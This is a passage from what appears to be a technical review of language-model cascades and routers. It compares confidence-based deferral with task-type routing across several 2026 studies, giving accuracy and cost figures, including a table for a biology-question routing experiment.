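Stronger models can benefit from handing over far fewer cases. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) sent roughly the least confident tenth of Jev's answers on a multilingual knowledge test to a GPT model. The score rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when the same number of answers was chosen at random. But passing on more cases doesn't always help. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested chains of up to three models, every deferral rate above zero lowered accuracy for one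 type of hallucination.

### Systems in use

Published results from language-model cascades in daily use are rare. The closest is *UCCI* (2026), which used 75,000 labeled queries from a production system that finds names and similar items in text. The researchers converted the small model's uncertainty into a calibrated probability of error and sent queries to the large model when that probability exceeded a threshold. This cut costs by 31% (95% confidence interval 27% to 35%) compared with using the large model for every query. The F1 score, which reflects both missed items and false ones, was 0.91. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to calibrating the uncertainty, and less to tuning the threshold.

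Educational testing has long handed uncertain cases to people. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* describes the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an automated scoring program that sends low-confidence essays to human raters. The paper also cites work on short-answer scoring, where a similar handover could remove serious scoring errors on about half of the test data.

### By case or by type of task

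A direct test of which signal to use would compare two rules for handing work on, with the same cases and the same budget. One rule would use the model's confidence in each case, and the other would use only the average accuracy on that type of task. Few studies come close to this, and the closest use other information about the case instead of stated confidence.

In *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, Tariq and Guinan (2026) compared such rules on three types of biology question. They fitted the rules on 180 earlier questions and fixed them before collecting answers to 144 new ones. The cheapest model was Claude Haiku 5.5, and the usual second model was GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the rules had a budget of $0.678 per 1,000 questions.

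| Rule | Questions passed from Haiku to GPT | Right, out of 144 | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model for each type of question | 0 | 85 | $0.637 |
| Learned deferral, after reading Haiku's response | 4 | 87 | $0.649 |
| Pass on every question Haiku failed to answer | 16 | 92 | $0.710 |
| Use GPT for everything | – | 86 | $0.826 |

The rule based on type chose Haiku for every question. Learned deferral got two more questions right, but this could easily be chance. Its advantage over a random mixture of the two models was 1.35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 3.47.

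The simple rule of handing GPT the questions Haiku didn't answer went about 5% over the budget. It was still cheaper than using GPT for everything and got six more questions right. Whether Haiku answers is a crude item-level signal, equivalent to a yes-or-no confidence rating, so this test gives some support to deciding case by case which questions to hand on.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, provides evidence for choosing a model by task type. Lee gave 14 models 294 questions of seven types, twice. The best single model got 245 right both times. For 29 of the remaining 49, at least one other model was right both times. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of those 29, and choosing separately for each language recovered two more. Only a case-by-case rule could recover the last six.

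Lee chose the model for each type using the same questions that measured the result, so 21 is probably too high. In addition, 5.4% of individual results differed between two runs of the same test. Differences of one or two questions, like the gain from learned deferral in the biology test, are therefore weak evidence for any rule.

Larger comparisons also suggest that question types account for much of the performance of routers, which read a question and pick a model to answer it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMRouterBench* that the leading routers performed about as well as a rule that picked the best model for each dataset in hindsight. Several, including a commercial one, did not beat the best single model. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), a rule based on average results for known question types did better on unfamiliar types than one that used whatever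 had worked on the 100 most similar questions.

Routers could still improve within each type of question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that the best router was 14 points less accurate than a perfect choice of model for each question, and that the gap was 7 to 16 points within the four largest subject groups. A router can't close all of this gap, because in a large pool one model will often be right by luck. None of these comparisons tests the answering model's own confidence, which may contain information that isn't in the question.

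*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, shows that confidence can help distinguish between cases of the same type. When Qwen2.5-32B answered a random half of the cases, 13.6% of its answers were wrong, compared with 4.4% when it answered the half in which it was most confident. Choosing the most confident half within each benchmark, which ruled out any gain from avoiding the harder benchmarks, gave an error rate of 4.9%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from telling apart cases of the same type, which a rule based on average accuracy cannot do.

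Confidence can also fail on a whole type of task without the ratings showing it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev on 15 labeling tasks with a confidence threshold of 0.9. On the median task, Jev kept 38% of the items and got 81.5% of those right, below the researchers' preset target of 85%. When the other items went to a language model, the combined results matched or beat those of the language model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost.

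On one task, judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, Jev was right on only 38.3% of the items it was confident about. Always giving the most common label would have done almost as well, at 37.1%. Escalation could not have solved this, because all 19 language models in the study scored below random guessing on F1 averaged over the labels. A smaller model trained specifically on the task had scored more than twice as high in an earlier study.

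Checking 20 of Jev's confident answers on this task would have revealed the problem, since only about eight would have been right instead of the 18 or more its confidences implied.
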